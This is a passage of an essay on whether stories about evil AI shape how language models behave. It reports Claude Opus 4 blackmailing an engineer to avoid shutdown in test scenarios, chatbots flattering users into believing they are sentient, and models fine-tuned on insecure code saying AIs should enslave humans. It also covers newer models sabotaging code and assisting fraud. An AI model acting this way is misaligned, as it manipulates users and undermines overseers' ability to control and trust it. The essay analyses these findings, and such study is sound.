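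Fewer tests have used newer models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told each copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps. In one text, a short news article about a plan to renovate three public libraries, they tracked 26 facts and phrases. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted well, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared.

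In their other studies, emotional language became flatter, especially expressions of moral anger and similar feelings, and texts of very different kinds drifted toward a calm, analytical style. Human readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. If Gemini changes stories about AI this way, it may be more likely to tone down a hateful machine than to invent one. It might also change "could cause a catastrophe" to "will cause a catastrophe", and readers would find that version more credible.

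The two groups' seemingly contradictory findings on negative content can both be true, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how strongly a text expressed emotion. A summary can report every death in a story without expressing any outrage. The groups also used different models and instructions.

None of these researchers set out to test an account of AI risk, but it would be easy to do. A researcher could run the two 60-word messages about a battery-designing computer, one indifferent and one hateful, through a current model thousands of times in an afternoon. Perez and colleagues' results suggest that the instruction would matter a great deal, and that a model would be much less likely to keep the machine indifferent when told to "continue this story" than when told to "summarize this".

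### Chatbots that announce an awakening

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model. The card describes conversations between two copies of the model that researchers had given no task. In nearly all of them, the copies turned to philosophy and their own consciousness, and many went on to effusive gratitude, spiritual language and finally strings of symbols or silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

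The word recalls Sperber's theory, and the conversations fit that theory in one respect, since different openings led to similar endings. But the speakers had no message to retell, and both were the same model. Even a thousand such conversations therefore mostly show the habits of one model, not whether different speakers would arrive at the same idea. The main chains of Perez and colleagues have the same limitation, since every participant in a chain was a copy of one model.

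The tendencies that shape how people retell stories depend on millions of minds and usually shift over years, but a company can retrain a model and change the attractor for every copy at once. If millions of people get their summaries from one model, a quirk that would be harmless in one journalist becomes a factor of attraction for all of them.

The blissful conversations are not awakening stories as defined here, because no machine in them becomes dangerous. In the coding table, they would affect only the inner-life column. The same is true of most 2025 newspaper and online forum accounts of users who believed they had awakened a chatbot. Typically, someone talked with the chatbot for weeks, asked what it was really like inside, and was told that it was conscious and that this user had helped it realize this.

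The user and the model produce such a story together. The user's questions suggest an awakening, the model continues in that direction, and its answer prompts the user to ask a more leading question. Companies also train chatbots partly on people's approval, which can reward agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Nearly every chatbot in the chat logs from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* claimed to be sentient, but the logs came from people who said that chatbot use had harmed them, so the logs can't show how often an ordinary conversation goes this way.

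The public learned of Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA through Lemoine, an engineer. By 2025 anyone with a phone could have a similar conversation and read a chatbot's first-person text about being conscious. That may make an awakening story more persuasive to that person than any film. Such conversations add nothing to the evidence that the machine is conscious, for the same reason that LaMDA's didn't.

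Moltbook, a site that opened in January 2026, looked like the discussion forum Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days, screenshots circulated of agents discussing whether they were conscious, founding a religion about lobsters and calling for an end to human rule. Some commentators took this for a society of machines waking up and turning on its makers.

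It is doubtful how much of the alarming material on Moltbook the AI agents came up with themselves. The security company Wiz got into the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. It also found that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li reasoned that irregular posting suggested a person was giving instructions, because agents left to themselves checked the site on a regular schedule. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Irregular timing is indirect evidence, and some accounts had posted too little to classify, but the most alarming posts are still poor evidence of what agents write unprompted.

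Even a fully autonomous agent on Moltbook would have been strongly prompted to write about machine rebellion. Its context identified it as an AI on a forum for AIs, and the text that models learn from contains many stories about what happens when machines start talking among themselves. People then chose which posts to share, presumably the most startling ones. The rebellion stories that reached the public were therefore shaped by the model's habits, its owner's instructions and a good deal of selection by the people sharing them, and a screenshot can't show how much each contributed.

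### Anthropic blames the stories

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also tested it in invented workplaces, with no real people involved, where it could misbehave. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials of such a scenario, and that models from other developers sometimes did the same.

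In May 2026 the company said on X that it thought the "original source" of this was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The accompanying technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says more cautiously that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, many examples of which depict an AI less well behaved than Anthropic would like. Anthropic's version for general readers gives the cause as the model's early training, which later training failed to correct, and doesn't name fiction as the source.

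The press then retold the claim. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do", and its quotation of the statement lacks "original", a word that had left room for later causes. On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected one of its articles, which had presented science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail. These retellings dropped expressions of doubt, as Gemini did with the library article, but they did not make a machine more evil.

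In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, its developer teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test had the model acting alone with access to email. Kutasov and colleagues think that because this training didn't cover that kind of situation, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

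In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved a good deal under its own name. One would expect this difference if the safety lessons were attached to the Claude character and the model's older expectations still applied to other AIs. Researchers also trained models on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on newly written stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

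The second result is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because good stories could improve a model's behavior even if bad ones hadn't caused the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient remedy contained no such stories. It was a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on scenarios nearly identical to the test, in which the AI simply behaved well, had only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well brought it down to about 3%, and the advice chats did as well with far less text. The model may therefore have lacked moral reasoning, regardless of what it had learned from novels.

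### Changing what a model reads about AI

A direct test has to change only the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using fairly small models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or negatively portrayed intelligent non-human characters such as HAL, about 9% of the total. For others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

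Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned option. The extra documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

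| Pretraining text | First set | Second set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The post-training figures come from tests in which the researchers also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

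This is the best evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it answers as an AI. Removing the discussion of AI helped, and adding good examples helped much more. The effect of bad examples is less clear. They did lasting harm when they came at the end of pretraining. When they were spread throughout it, they made little difference at first, and after post-training that model did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad habit more easily if the model has seen many examples of it.

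The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed research papers and news about AI as well as stories with AI villains, and the artificial documents included lecture transcripts and news articles as well as science fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction separately, with stories such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion, it worked much worse than documents about specific dangerous choices. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it used larger models and wrote its stories around the principles it wanted Claude to follow. Choosing between two written options is also very different from blackmailing somebody, and training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance.

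Most of the misaligned answers are not villainous. Tice and colleagues designed them to be useful for a wide range of goals, citing Bostrom's 2012 paper, and drew the questions from writing about AI safety. A model that picks them is avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or protecting its goals. If models learn this behavior from text about AI, they could learn it as well from the careful version of the indifferent-goal argument as from *The Terminator*, and perhaps better, since the argument explains why the behavior is useful.

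Some evidence points to research rather than fiction. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published experiments, and that the company had to take extra steps to stop it. The article also describes how a model can learn a role from a description alone. Researchers trained one on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example.

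### Bad code and a villain's voice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues produced something much closer to a film villain, apparently by accident. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about one answer in five was malicious. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

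A plausible explanation is that a model trained on such examples has to infer what sort of assistant would write them. Secret sabotage fits a malicious character, who would also have opinions about much more than code. People make a similar inference when they supply a motive for harm. The model may have inferred a harmful person from harmful conduct, but the inference changed its own behavior, whereas a human listener would change only the story.

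The character need not be Skynet, because a model could assemble a malicious AI from the many human villains, internet trolls and con artists in its training text, without drawing on science fiction. Tice and colleagues tested whether extra documents about well-behaved AIs would protect a model against this spread of bad behavior, and found that they did not. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which the balance of good and bad AIs in the training text decides which character appears.

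### Other causes

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies whether writing about misaligned AI makes AI misaligned, told Transformer that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the failures researchers find in AI systems look suspiciously like those predicted in earlier blog posts and papers. The models may have learned the failures from that writing, the writers may have been right, or researchers may be finding what they decided to look for.

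A science fiction writer who commented under the article defended the second possibility, arguing that fictional and real AIs both resist being switched off because staying on is an instrumental goal. The reasoning in Anthropic's transcripts fits this explanation fairly well. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model has the goal of serving American interests and writes that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". It then decides to use Kyle's affair against him. Its reasoning shows no hatred of Kyle and follows the same logic as Russell's coffee robot. However, the model could have learned that logic from Russell, and its written reasoning may not reveal what produced the blackmail.

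Another explanation is that the test scenario was written like a drama. It had an affair, a deadline and a set of emails, and a model may continue such a plot without having any settled tendency to blackmail. If the model were only playing along with fiction, one might expect it to behave worst when it recognized the fiction. But *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 study, found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. This is some evidence against the simple role-playing explanation, though saying "this is real" could also be part of the role, and a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

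The training methods could be at fault too. Anthropic considered whether its own post-training had rewarded the behavior and concluded that it hadn't, partly because further training of a similar kind slightly improved the behavior. An AI company has an interest in blaming something other than its own work, although Anthropic also admitted to gaps in its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their remedies would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automatic scorer, a motive that is uncommon in films.

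More recent failures don't follow the familiar script either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. A film villain might do the first two, but coaching a whistleblower is closer to the role of a hero's ally. Blackmail has been absent from the results of Anthropic's tests since late 2025, but Silicon Canals points out that the training text of later models may have included descriptions of the test, so a perfect score could partly reflect models recognizing it.

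Text about AI clearly can influence language models, as Tice and colleagues showed under controlled conditions. It is a reasonable guess that evil-AI fiction in particular caused Claude's blackmail, but nobody has tested this by removing only the fiction from the training data.

### If the models do copy the villains

If the guess is right and some systems do behave like the villains of the stories they learned from, the evil-machine story would be less of a distortion when people tell it about those systems. It would still misrepresent Bostrom's example, which needs no malice, though his orthogonality thesis allows for cruel goals. But a reporter who called a model from Betley's experiment hostile to people would be fairly describing what it wrote.

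Even then, a model that plays a villain may have no feelings about its victims, much as an actor bears no grudge against the person he stabs on stage. It could still do harm if it had access to real email or weapons. The cause would also differ from the one in the indifferent-goal argument, because the danger would come from imitating a particular character, and a different character might be harmless.

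The remedies therefore differ. Transformer lists several proposals, including removing stories of AI villains from the training text, labeling them as bad examples, and writing large numbers of stories about kind AIs. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. Neither measure would do much about a system that has worked out for itself that it can't finish a task, such as fetching coffee, if someone switches it off.

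People who retell the indifferent-goal argument as a tale of an evil machine add to the text that future models learn from. If this makes some models slightly more villainous, newspapers will be able to report that behavior accurately, and the next models will learn from those reports too. The earlier matrix assumed that a story's popularity had no effect on the machines it described. That assumption may be wrong for language models, but nobody has measured the size of any such effect.
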